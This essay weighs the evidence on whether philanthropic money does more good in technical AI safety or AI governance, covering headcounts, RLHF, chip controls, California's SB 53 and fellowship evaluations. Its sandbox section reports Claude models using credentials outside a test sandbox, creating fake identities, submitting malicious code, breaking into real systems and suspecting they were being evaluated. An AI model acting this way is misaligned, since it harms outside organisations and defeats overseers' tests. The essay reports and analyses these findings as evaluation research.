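Neither figure would cover a researcher's salary, partly because the funding and headcounts are from different years, and both fields had fewer people in 2023. If each grew at a steady rate between McAleese's 2022 and 2025 estimates, there were about 380 technical and 170 governance FTEs in 2023. The same money then comes to $65,000 per technical FTE and $108,000 per governance FTE, which makes governance much more expensive per FTE than technical work instead of slightly cheaper.

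The headcount and the grants also cover different people. The headcount includes staff at AI companies and government institutes, whose salaries mostly don't come from the grants. Adding the British taskforce's £100 million, split two to one like the institute's staff in McAleese's tables, raises the figures per person to about $285,000 and $350,000. Those look more like the cost of employing someone, but only because money announced for several years is counted in one.

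Computing bills distort the comparison even when the years and boundaries match. Suppose both sides spend $250,000 per person on pay and overheads, and technical groups spend another $150,000 per person on computing. Technical work then costs 60% more per FTE, but that figure doesn't show whether the work is poor value or whether the extra computing helps each researcher get more done.

### Does a smaller field mean a higher marginal return?

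People usually count workers, as they add up spending, to find out which field is more neglected. If we again assume that each doubling of a field adds the same benefit, one more person is worth *a/N*, where *N* is the number of people in the field and *a* measures its tractability. With 600 technical workers, 500 governance workers and equal tractability, adding one governance worker is worth as much as adding 1.2 technical workers.

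The uncertainty in the counts is large enough to reverse that advantage. Using Olson's company figures raises it to about 1.8, while counting evaluations as governance lowers it to 0.86, which favours technical work. Tractability matters just as much. On the original counts, someone who thinks that doubling the technical field would do 1.3 times as much good as doubling governance should prefer technical work.

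The inference also depends on returns diminishing at the same rate in both fields. If an additional person was equally valuable in both when each had 100 people, and every doubling since has halved that value, an additional person is now 1.2 times as valuable in governance as in technical work. If each doubling instead cut the value by 50% in governance but only 43% in technical work, perhaps because technical projects are easier to run side by side, an additional person is more valuable in technical work by about the same margin. Nobody has measured either rate, and the comparison would require estimates precise enough to distinguish 43% from 50%.

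Returns may not diminish smoothly. If a bill needs 100 votes to pass, the first 99 achieve nothing without the last. When a commenter compared AI safety's headcount with the far larger climate workforce, McAleese cited as extremes the Apollo programme, which took about 400,000 people, and the law of gravitation, which took one. He thought projects such as the Human Genome Project, with around 3,000 researchers, were closer comparisons. Governance has no obvious equivalent, since the number of people needed to pass a law depends largely on who opposes it.

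Finally, more funding does not always lead to more staff. 80,000 Hours describes safety jobs that draw hundreds of applicants, few of whom have what employers want. IAPS, an AI policy institute, received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but only a few from qualified people for a job helping to run it. In a headcount, that vacancy would look like a sign of neglect, although a larger grant might not have filled it.

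## Records of outcomes: what each kind of work can show for its money

Budgets and headcounts measure what goes into each field. To compare what comes out, it helps to use a ladder with four steps:

1. *Output*: someone produces a paper, a policy brief, a dataset or a trained researcher.
2. *Uptake*: a company adopts the method, or a legislature passes the law.
3. *Changed behaviour*: models, companies or states act differently.
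4. *Lower risk*: a catastrophe becomes less likely.

Each step is closer to what a funder wants and harder to trace back to a grant. A foundation can show that it paid for a paper, but by the time a company behaves differently, dozens of other people have usually contributed to the change. Progress can also stop at any step, since companies can ignore a law and an adopted method can make things worse.

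Researchers can test a technical safety method by running a model thousands of times with and without it, and can measure the change in the model's behaviour within days. Outsiders often can't tell whether a company uses the method, though, because companies often keep their training methods secret. For governance work, anyone can look up whether a bill passed, but nobody can rerun the legislative session without the advocates to measure their effect.

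### Training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is probably the most widely adopted method to have come out of technical safety research. People compare pairs of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they would prefer, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second predicts people will like. This helps with goals that are hard to write as a formula, such as a good backflip or, much harder, "do what people want". In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

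OpenAI later applied the method to language models. Ouyang and colleagues reported in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022) that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. On tasks that required working only from a supplied text, the trained models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These comparisons show that RLHF reached the third step. But the trained models also followed instructions to produce toxic text, and wrote more of it than GPT-3 did when the researchers asked for it.

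OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way and released it in November 2022, and the argument over whether RLHF lowered risk has continued since. Critics say RLHF turned an awkward research tool into a product, which drew money into a race to build stronger models. They also say it rewards answers people like, whether or not they are true. Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), arguing that researchers needed to get simple methods working before they could study harder ones, and that other people would soon have made language models usable anyway.

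The second of those arguments implies that the early work on RLHF mattered less, but it mostly doesn't change whether that work did good or harm. If another team would have developed RLHF a year later, the early work brought forward both its benefits and its harms by about a year. Christiano's argument about harder methods is more relevant to whether the work did good or harm, and it depends on whether those methods end up working.

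The cost is only partly known. Applying RLHF to the largest model took less than 2% of the computing OpenAI used to train GPT-3, but OpenAI did not publish what it spent on salaries. Philanthropy's share is even less clear. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in general support about three months before the 2017 paper, and wrote at the time that it expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, which included a board seat. The best-known grant made around the time of this technical success was therefore made largely for a governance reason.

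### Sandbox-breaking in Claude models

A sandbox is a closed environment that keeps an AI agent away from outside systems. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials (such as passwords or access keys) or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released between the two, did so in 3.3%, so the company had already found a way to keep the rate low before it released Mythos 5.2.

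This large measured change in behaviour happened within months. It is much harder to say how far it lowered risk, because a model with a good average score can still behave very badly in particular cases. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model's overall level of misaligned behaviour was low and similar to that of an earlier model. In July, during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Anthropic called the behaviour severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026).

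After the summer's incidents, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The rating was still "low" in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, and again for Mythos 5.2, although both models had sandbox-breaking rates less than a tenth of Mythos 5's. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with the rating for Mythos 5.2, but in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) he also described such marginal judgements as "a function of vibes", saying that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides.

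Capabilities were rising at the same time, which is a good reason not to lower the rating in step with the test results. A model that tries to escape a sandbox less often, but would be better at escaping, is not clearly safer. On a benchmark of 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards off.

#### Who paid for the fall

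Anthropic paid for the training that produced the fall and for the tests that measured it. The evaluation group METR also examined Mythos 5.2, but for its ability to do AI research. METR worked under an unpaid agreement and drafted its own summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text (METR, 2026). METR is a nonprofit funded by donations, so philanthropists paid for its evaluation, while British taxpayers paid for AISI's.

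In one documented case, outside scrutiny by METR helped bring to light an incident that Anthropic had missed. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Its search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a fourth, which staff found in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Nobody has shown that METR's involvement changed how Anthropic trains its models.

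Anthropic also had a commercial reason to fix the problem, since few customers want an agent that takes passwords without permission. It might have achieved the same reduction without philanthropic funding. The result is better evidence that developers can reduce this kind of misbehaviour when they try than that grants cause them to. Philanthropy may have helped earlier by training researchers whom Anthropic later hired, but no public record connects those researchers to the reduction.

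#### What the fall means if the model suspects a test

Mythos 5.2 wrote more often than other recent Claude models that it might be in a test, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in a separate test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

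A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *q* be the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test, and suppose, as the worst case, that it never breaks out when it does. All of the 3.1% must then come from the remaining scenarios, so the rate among those is 3.1% divided by (1 − *q*):

| Share of scenarios with suspicion | Worst-case rate without suspicion |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
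| 50% | 6.2% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 96% | 78% |

Below about 92%, even the worst case is lower than Mythos 5's 39%, so the improvement is real. Above that, the sandbox result alone can't rule out that an unsuspecting Mythos 5.2 behaves worse than Mythos 5 did. AISI's 96% comes from a different test, so it can't be put directly into the formula, but it shows that values this high are possible.

Tests could also overstate how often a model misbehaves, because a model that believes nothing around it is real may be more willing to break things. In the four incidents, the evaluation had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists, as one limitation of its analysis, that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

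Researchers can test this directly by suppressing the internal activity associated with suspicion and rerunning the scenarios. Anthropic did this in 2025 with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Having an outside group repeat the test on Mythos 5.2 would be more useful to a funder than a more precise estimate of the 3.1% figure.

### A think tank and the chip controls

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy. Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency, led it when it opened. According to Good Ventures' *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the plan was for CSET to provide nonpartisan technical analysis and advice on emerging technologies and security.

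Supporters of AI governance work often credit CSET with influencing the export controls of October 2022, which restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them. The grant could plausibly have contributed to those controls. In 2020 two CSET researchers, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn, argued for controls on chipmaking equipment in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*. Matheny, Khan and their colleague Tarun Chhabra all later worked in the Biden White House. If CSET did shape the controls, it probably did so as much through these people as through its papers, which would fit Dafoe's guess that most of the value of governance research lies outside the research product.

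But the US government was already moving in this direction. The first Trump administration put the Chinese company Huawei on a trade blacklist in May 2019, when CSET was a few months old. It also pressed the Dutch government to stop the equipment maker ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China. Matheny had been a senior official before he founded the centre, and might well have returned to government without it. So CSET may have caused controls that would otherwise not have existed, improved the details of controls that were coming anyway, or only employed for two years the people who later wrote them. The public evidence doesn't show which of these happened, and they differ enormously in value.

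CSET's funders make modest claims about its influence. Coefficient Giving credits CSET with compiling detailed data on AI investment, semiconductors and governance, and does not mention the chip controls. The Hewlett Foundation, a smaller funder, states in its 2024 grant record, *Georgetown University*, that CSET "has helped policy leaders" respond to the rapid expansion of AI, but does not name a decision. These modest claims are only weak evidence that CSET had little influence. Officials rarely like to hear that a think tank wrote their policy, so a think tank that wants to keep its access has a reason to stay quiet. CSET staff also reviewed Open Philanthropy's grant page before publication, so the page is not an independent account.

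The $55 million figure is also too low as a cost. Open Philanthropy later gave another $42 million, which brought the centre's total funding to more than $100 million, according to CSET. In March 2022 the Hewlett Foundation added $3 million for a project on AI and cybersecurity. But most of this money paid for work on other subjects. The cost of the chip research alone would be much lower, but nobody has published that figure.

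The controls changed company behaviour, though partly in ways officials had not wanted. Nvidia soon designed slightly weaker chips that it could still sell to China, and the Commerce Department tightened the rules a year later. It is unclear whether the controls lower the risk of a catastrophe, because they may give American developers more room to be careful or may deepen a rivalry that makes both countries less careful.

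### A California law after a veto

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. Its sponsors included the campaign arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that also does technical research. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings.

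Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. In June 2025 they recommended more transparency from developers, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener built much of this into SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 is much weaker than the bill it followed. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Each violation can cost them up to $1 million. They don't have to hire outside auditors.

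The sequence shows how much an assessment of governance spending depends on when it is made. In October 2024 an evaluator would have recorded the money spent on SB 1047 as a complete loss. A year later the same spending looked like an early step towards SB 53. Both verdicts might be wrong. Without the fight over SB 1047 there might have been no expert group and no SB 53, but a modest transparency bill might instead have passed in 2024, before opponents had organised.

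There is some evidence of changed company behaviour. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 describes its risk tests as following two documents, its Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company wrote to comply with SB 53. But Anthropic had adopted the scaling policy in 2023, two years before the law. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others promised to publish similar frameworks. For these companies, the law mostly makes a voluntary promise legally binding. It will have its largest effect if a developer one day wants to abandon its framework and the law prevents it. Until then, the companies' behaviour will look much the same with or without the law.

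There is no public total for what advocates spent on either bill. California's lobbying filings, like the federal ones, don't divide spending by bill. A patient researcher could use them to estimate rough upper and lower bounds on the lobbying costs, but those bounds would leave out spending on research and public campaigning.

Credit for SB 53 is also hard to divide. Wiener, the sponsors, the expert group and Anthropic, which endorsed the bill shortly before it passed, can all claim a part in it. If the bill needed both Wiener and the expert group, each can truthfully say that it would have failed without them. A funder who credits each with the whole law will count it twice. The same problem arises in technical work, but a paper's author list at least gives a starting point for dividing credit.

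### The four cases together

| Case | Furthest step with evidence | Known cost | Without the funded work | Who claims credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Changed behaviour of models | Computing for the largest early model; no total | Others would probably have developed it or something similar, perhaps within a few years | OpenAI's researchers and Christiano; critics credit it with speeding up the race |
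| Fall in sandbox-breaking | Changed behaviour of models in tests | None published; Anthropic paid | Anthropic had commercial reasons to do it anyway | Anthropic |
| CSET and chip controls | Uptake and changed behaviour, but the link to CSET is uncertain | $55 million at founding, over $100 million in all, for every subject | Some controls already existed; their later form might have differed | Mostly supporters; the funders claim less |
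| SB 53 | Uptake, and some changed behaviour | None published | Several companies already had frameworks, but could drop them | Wiener, the sponsors and other supporters |

None of the four cases has all three of the inputs needed to calculate a return, which are a cost, a counterfactual and a change in risk. Technical work has the better evidence of changed behaviour, but in the strongest example a company did the work with its own money. In governance, it is easier to find philanthropic money connected to an outcome but harder to show that the money caused it.

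Like the nuclear task force, these cases are famous. To get a fair sample, a researcher would follow every grant a funder made in a given year, including those that led nowhere.

### What the largest funder counts as success

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* has the longest public list of past successes, covering ten years of grantmaking. The funder wrote it to attract other donors, so the examples are presumably its best.

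National AI safety institutes have adopted benchmarks that Coefficient Giving funded. Evaluators use two of them, Cybench for cybersecurity and LAB-Bench for biology, to test new models before release. The UK AI Security Institute now does the kind of AI control research that Redwood Research pioneered. The British government, major newspapers and the 2025 International AI Safety Report have cited Epoch AI's data on trends in AI.

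Other examples are outputs, such as CSET's datasets, Theorem's tools for checking AI-written code, and early research at RAND and the Center for New American Security on chip security and model theft. The rest are about people. Coefficient Giving lists scholarships and career grants whose recipients later founded research organisations, the MATS fellowship, and BlueDot Impact's courses, which had trained more than 4,500 people. Programme evaluations can partly show what such training costs per researcher.

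The list includes no laws and no measured changes in how a model, a company or a state behaves. This doesn't prove that the grants produced none. A funder may leave out a law because claiming one could embarrass its grantees, and most of the work is recent. But Coefficient Giving introduces the list as showing that well-targeted philanthropy can "meaningfully reduce worst-case risks", and the examples show neither that anyone acted differently nor that risk fell as a result. A benchmark lowers risk only if someone acts on a bad result, for example by delaying a release.

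The list also leaves out costs and failures. Impressive results could still be a poor return if they cost enough, while a few important grants could make the return excellent even if the list were short. Readers can't use the list to rank the two fields either, because many of its entries, such as benchmarks and Epoch's data, serve both.

### The midterm elections

The US midterm elections of November 2026 gave governance advocates a more visible result. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) judged that the pro-safety campaign groups did well and the AI industry's did poorly. It also thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although any bill would still need President Trump's signature. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

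A win for a friendly candidate sits below uptake on the ladder, since no law has passed yet. The wins are also poor evidence that the campaign groups changed anything. Democrats took both houses by wide margins, and Transformer judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. A group that had mostly backed Democrats in competitive seats would have seen many of its candidates win even if its advertisements had no effect.

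Groups can also choose likely winners. Suppose a group backs 20 candidates who each have an 80% chance of winning without its help. If its money has no effect, it should expect 16 wins and will get 18 or more about one time in five. A record of 18 out of 20 would therefore be weak evidence that the money helped, even though it would look excellent in a report to donors.

Experiments on campaigning give another reason for caution. Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate was that campaign contact had no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. They found that it was more persuasive in primaries and ballot measure campaigns, where voters can't simply follow their party. A donor who wants votes for AI safety might therefore get more from funding a primary campaign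 than from funding a close race in November.

However, counting votes may miss the main effect. Industry groups build large political funds partly to make legislators afraid of supporting regulation. If legislators saw these groups spend heavily and lose, more of them may be willing to sponsor a bill in 2027. Interviews with legislative staff could provide some evidence for this, as could comparing how members in targeted and untargeted seats vote on AI bills.

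### Harm on both sides

Both kinds of work can do damage, which the lists of successes leave out. RLHF was meant to make AI safer but may have sped up the race to build it. Safety testing has led to attacks on outsiders, both in the four incidents at Anthropic and in an AISI cybersecurity test. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how agents in the AISI test took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and had resumed most of its evaluations by October. In governance, chip controls may encourage China to build an industry that the US can't restrict, and an ambitious bill such as SB 1047 may provoke opponents to organise against later, more modest ones. Harm from a test is easier to document, because there are transcripts and victims. Nobody can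 list the laws that failed because an earlier campaign had gone badly, so a simple count of known harms would probably make governance look safer than it is.

### Why the two records have no common unit

The best evidence from technical work is a rate, such as the share of test scenarios in which a model breaks out of a sandbox, while governance work produces single events, such as the signing of a law. To calculate a return on either, a funder has to estimate how much the work lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

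Suppose $10 million in technical grants would cut a misbehaviour rate by one percentage point, and $10 million in governance grants would raise the chance of passing a law like SB 53 by five points. A funder might estimate that the lower misbehaviour rate would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, and that the law, if passed, would reduce it by 0.1 points. The governance grants would then reduce it by 5% of 0.1, or 0.005 points, which is half as much as the technical grants. If the funder instead estimates that the law would reduce the chance by 0.4 points, the governance grants would reduce it by 0.02 points, twice as much as the technical grants. The sandbox results and the text of SB 53 provide no reason to prefer one estimate of the law's effect to the other.

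## Programme evaluations: cost per researcher, paper or career change

An evaluator can divide a training programme's cost by the number of participants who went on to work on AI safety. Calculating the cost per result is harder for a law, so the few published figures come mostly from field-building, and mostly from its technical side.

### The Center for AI Safety's models

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety commissioned models of seven field-building programmes, some of which it ran. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers a prize and two conference events. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers courses, stipends and a university group.

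Both use a unit called the *quality-adjusted research year* (QARY). One QARY is a year of work by a research scientist of average ability on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them). A professor's year counts as ten scientist-years, and an engineer's or PhD student's year counts as a tenth of one. Research on trojans (hidden behaviours planted in an AI system) counts ten times as much as research on robustness.

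For each participant, the models calculate

QARYs = s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) · r(t) · p(t) · d(t) · k(t) dt

Here *s* is the weight for the person's job and *a* is their ability. The other terms change over a 60-year horizon: *h* is time spent on research, *r* the relevance of the topic, *p* productivity, *d* a discount for later research, and *k* the chance that the person still works in AI. The models make this calculation with and without the programme, and the difference is the benefit. In the simplest example, a $100,000 programme moves 100 scientists from irrelevant topics to slightly relevant ones, with *r* rising from 0 to 0.01 for 60 years. Each contributes 0.6 QARYs, so the programme produces 60, or 600 per $1 million.

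| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (rationality, some AI safety) | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| Undergraduate course in machine-learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge (a prize) | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at the NeurIPS conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
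| Social at the NeurIPS conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| For comparison: a top scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| For comparison: a top PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The social's estimated benefit exceeds that of a year's work by a scientist ten times as able as the average, at about a hundredth of the cost. Because the social costs only about $15 per attendee, the model includes roughly 350 people, many of them professors. It assumes that the event very slightly changes what they study for years afterwards, but nobody measured that change. If the real shift was half as large, the benefit would halve too. The Center also warned that socials scale much less well than workshops or prizes, so the average return of 29,000 QARYs per $1 million is a poor guide to the return on a second social.

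Another influential assumption is that research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay. A funder who accepts this would consider one year of research today worth six years of research done eight years from now, roughly when third-year undergraduates would finish a PhD. Someone who thinks research gains 20% a year, perhaps because it needs more advanced models, would consider it worth only 0.23 years of research done then. This difference of about 26 times can decide whether student or professional programmes look better.

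QARYs also can't be used to compare technical research with governance, because they give no value to work by politicians, lobbyists or military leaders. The campaign for SB 1047, which the Center's campaign arm sponsored a year later, would have scored zero. The Center suggested that a user could set an exchange rate between QARYs and other goods, but setting that rate would require a judgement about their relative value, which is what a funder wants to find out.

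### AI Safety Camp

Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024) followed participants in the camp, which puts people into small teams for a few weeks to work on a research project with a mentor. Holton and Yagudin disclose that the camp's organisers commissioned the assessment and that Arb's two directors are alumni of the camp. They say that Holton investigated independently.

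Holton and Yagudin surveyed participants from every camp and got 24 replies, a response rate of about 10%. Because enthusiasts are more likely to reply, they also looked up the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. Of these, 21 first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting the camp project. After excluding those who already had research experience in a related field, they were left with eight whose careers had plausibly changed direction.

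The organisers proposed spending $60,000 to $300,000 a year on future camps, with roughly 100 participants. The cost per new researcher depends heavily on how one counts:

| Measure | Share converted | Cost per researcher at $60,000 | Cost per researcher at $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First publication after the camp | 20.8% | $2,900 | $14,400 |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 16.7% | $3,600 | $18,000 |
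| First publication, no related experience before | 7.9% | $7,600 | $37,900 |
| Survey, counting all non-respondents as unaffected | 1.6% | $37,000 | $187,000 |

Holton and Yagudin chose a conversion rate of 5–10%, which gives middle estimates of $12,000 and $30,000. With eight conversions among 101 people, sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%. The calculation also divides a proposed budget by the success rate of past camps, which were smaller.

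They compared these costs with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which paid about $53,000 a year to people training themselves in safety research and about $80,000 a year to working researchers. The camp looks cheap by comparison, but its cost doesn't include paying the researcher afterwards. If the same funder then pays the $80,000, the first year of research costs $92,000 to $110,000 in total, most of it salary. If a company or government pays the salary instead, the funder pays only for the camp.

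The result in QARYs depends heavily on the assumptions used to convert it. In the discussion below the assessment, a commenter credited each new researcher with ten QARYs at $30,000 each, which gives 333 per $1 million. Applying the Center's 20% discount and counting only half of the alumni as scientists cut this to about 75. A three-year delay before people enter the field would halve that. With the same evidence about participants, the camp is level with undergraduate stipends on the first figure and well below a student group on the last.

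### What fellowships report

MATS gives fellows a mentor, an office and a stipend for a few months of research. It surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 78% were working on AI alignment, including the 29% who were doing so independently. The share among all alumni of those programmes could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the people who didn't reply were working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were.

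When the same survey asked whether alumni would have failed to produce their publication without MATS, 78% answered either "possibly" or "probably". This figure is hard to interpret because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" could mean only a small chance. Also, 30% said they would have come without a stipend, and people that keen might well have entered the field without MATS.

A later survey, in 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS warns that it over-represents engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's effect. The survey's categories are also hard to interpret because they overlap. Among 18 respondents from one cohort, 94% worked at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab. A funder who cares whether alumni do safety research or build stronger models would want the categories separated.

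Neither survey gives a cost per result, but a reader can estimate one. When Ryan Kidd of MATS was raising money for its 2026 programmes, he put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800 and said that 80% of pre-2025 alumni work on AI safety. That comes to $51,000 per alumnus in the field. The cost has probably risen since. MATS offered its autumn 2026 fellows $5,000 a month plus $8,000 a month for computing, which would total $39,000 over three months, before housing, meals, travel or staff. The fellowship also uses the time of senior researchers who mentor without pay, and no budget accounts for what they would otherwise have done.

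The closest equivalent in AI governance is the three-month fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that about 60% of alumni are in a longer-term AI governance role a year after they finish. Its account of the programme includes no response rate, cost per fellow or comparison group. GovAI has built its first full database of alumni careers, which could provide some of this missing information.

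Kidd's 80% and GovAI's 60% count different outcomes, so they don't show that technical fellowships work better. Kidd's figure covers any work on AI safety, while GovAI's counts only longer-term governance roles and so excludes alumni who move into technical safety. MATS's first survey found 49% in a job or internship on alignment. That definition is closer to GovAI's, and the figure is lower than GovAI's 60%.

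### The missing comparison

*Do AI safety talent programmes work*, a 2026 study by the evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters, examines how 17 talent programmes report their results. They include MATS, BlueDot Impact, AI Safety Camp and two fellowships that place people in policy, Talos and Horizon. It reports that none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome. BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, reported that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define the term.

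Here is an invented example of what the missing comparison can do. Two fellowships each cost $40,000 per fellow:

| | Technical fellowship | Governance fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows in the field two years later | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Similar people in the field without the fellowship | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Apparent cost per person | $50,000 | $67,000 |
| Cost per additional person | $200,000 | $100,000 |

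The technical fellowship reports a higher placement rate and a lower cost, but the governance fellowship adds twice as many people. With real programmes, the difference could favour either one, since nobody has published the figures in the second row.

Even that row would show only whether the fellows would have entered the field anyway. Thomas-Walters points out that, without them, an employer might have hired somebody equally good. If that is true for half of the 20 additional people in the technical example, the cost of each real addition doubles to $400,000. Such replacement is more likely for junior jobs than for senior ones. Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) describes senior talent as scarce, though it warns that many published sources on hiring are outdated or unreliable.

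Counting additional people can also understate a programme's value. Kidd replied to the audit that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into the field faster. Suppose the 60 people who would have entered the field anyway start six months earlier because of the technical fellowship. That adds 30 years of work, as much as the 20 additional people do in a year and a half, but a count taken two years later would leave it all out.

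Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the investigations, so the largest funder may know much more than is public. ML4Good, which runs training bootcamps, also replied. The audit prompted it to publish an assessment with a response rate and a full cost per outcome, and it plans to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

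#### Using the applicants who just missed out

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected, which is called a regression discontinuity design. Programmes already score their applicants, and those just above and below the cutoff should be similar, so a jump in later outcomes at the cutoff would be the programme's effect. Much of the follow-up needs no survey, because jobs and publications are usually public.

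Cohorts are small, however. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 80% in the share who enter the field, a study needs about 80 people in each group. Detecting a rise to 70% takes about 350, and a rise to 65% nearly 1,500. MATS takes about 120 fellows at a time and LASR Labs, another programme in the audit, takes 12 to 16. Only those near the cutoff are useful for the comparison, so several programmes would have to pool their data.

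Some rejected applicants in a comparison group will later get into MATS or another fellowship. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of about 2,200 applicants in one round had applied before. The study would therefore measure what one more place adds in a field that already has many fellowships, which is closer to what a funder needs to know than the effect of having no fellowships at all.

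Someone who has worked with ML4Good objected that the best three people in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined, and that comparing the 15th applicant with the 16th doesn't show how the programme affects those three. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Neither has data to support their claim. People near the cutoff are the right ones to study when a funder is deciding whether to pay for ten more places, but perhaps not when it is deciding whether the programme should exist.

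### Manifund's grant to Timaeus

Some funders evaluate their past grants instead of following participants. Since 2023, Manifund has run a "regranting" programme, which gives budgets to individuals who choose the grants. In August 2023, four of them gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, an interpretability research group. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund treats its grant as if it were an early stake in a startup, and calculates that the stake grew to $7.6 million, 53 times the original amount and more than the $5.2 million it has spent on all its regranting.

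The comparison with a startup is misleading because later funding is a cost of research, not a benefit. If Coefficient Giving had doubled its grant, Manifund's return on this measure would have risen without any additional research. The $160 million shows that a well-informed funder expects a lot from the merged organisation, but using it to value the first grant relies on Coefficient Giving's judgement, which would itself need to be evaluated.

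Manifund chose Timaeus for its retrospective because Timaeus succeeded. It argues that in hits-based giving, "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program". If one grant did more good than the whole budget cost, the programme was worth its cost, unless some of the failures did harm. But a donor who uses that success to predict the next grant may mistake luck for skill. Suppose 100 people each make 20 grants, and every grant has a 2% chance of becoming a hit, whoever picks it. About 33 of the people will have at least one hit to write about by luck alone.

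As with SB 53, several parties can claim the same success. MATS lists Timaeus among the organisations its alumni founded, and Kidd was one of the people behind Manifund's grant. Apollo Research appears in MATS's figures, in the AI Safety Camp organisers' list of alumni jobs, and in Manifund's list of top grants. Manifund notes that its $335,000 for Apollo came after $2 million from others.

Manifund's list also includes a $38,000 policy grant to ChinaTalk, a publication that at the time ran on about $35,000 a year. It now has five full-time staff and did notable early reporting on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Valuing grants by how much money the recipients later raised would put ChinaTalk far below Timaeus, even if its reporting changed an important decision, because a publication needs much less money than a research laboratory. Manifund has a public dashboard of all its regrants, so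 a researcher could score them all on something other than money raised.

### One method for both fields

No published evaluation uses the same method to measure the effect of technical and governance programmes. The audit covers both, but it assesses their reporting, not their effect. Some AI Safety Camp alumni took jobs at GovAI, but Arb did not estimate separate conversion rates for the two fields.

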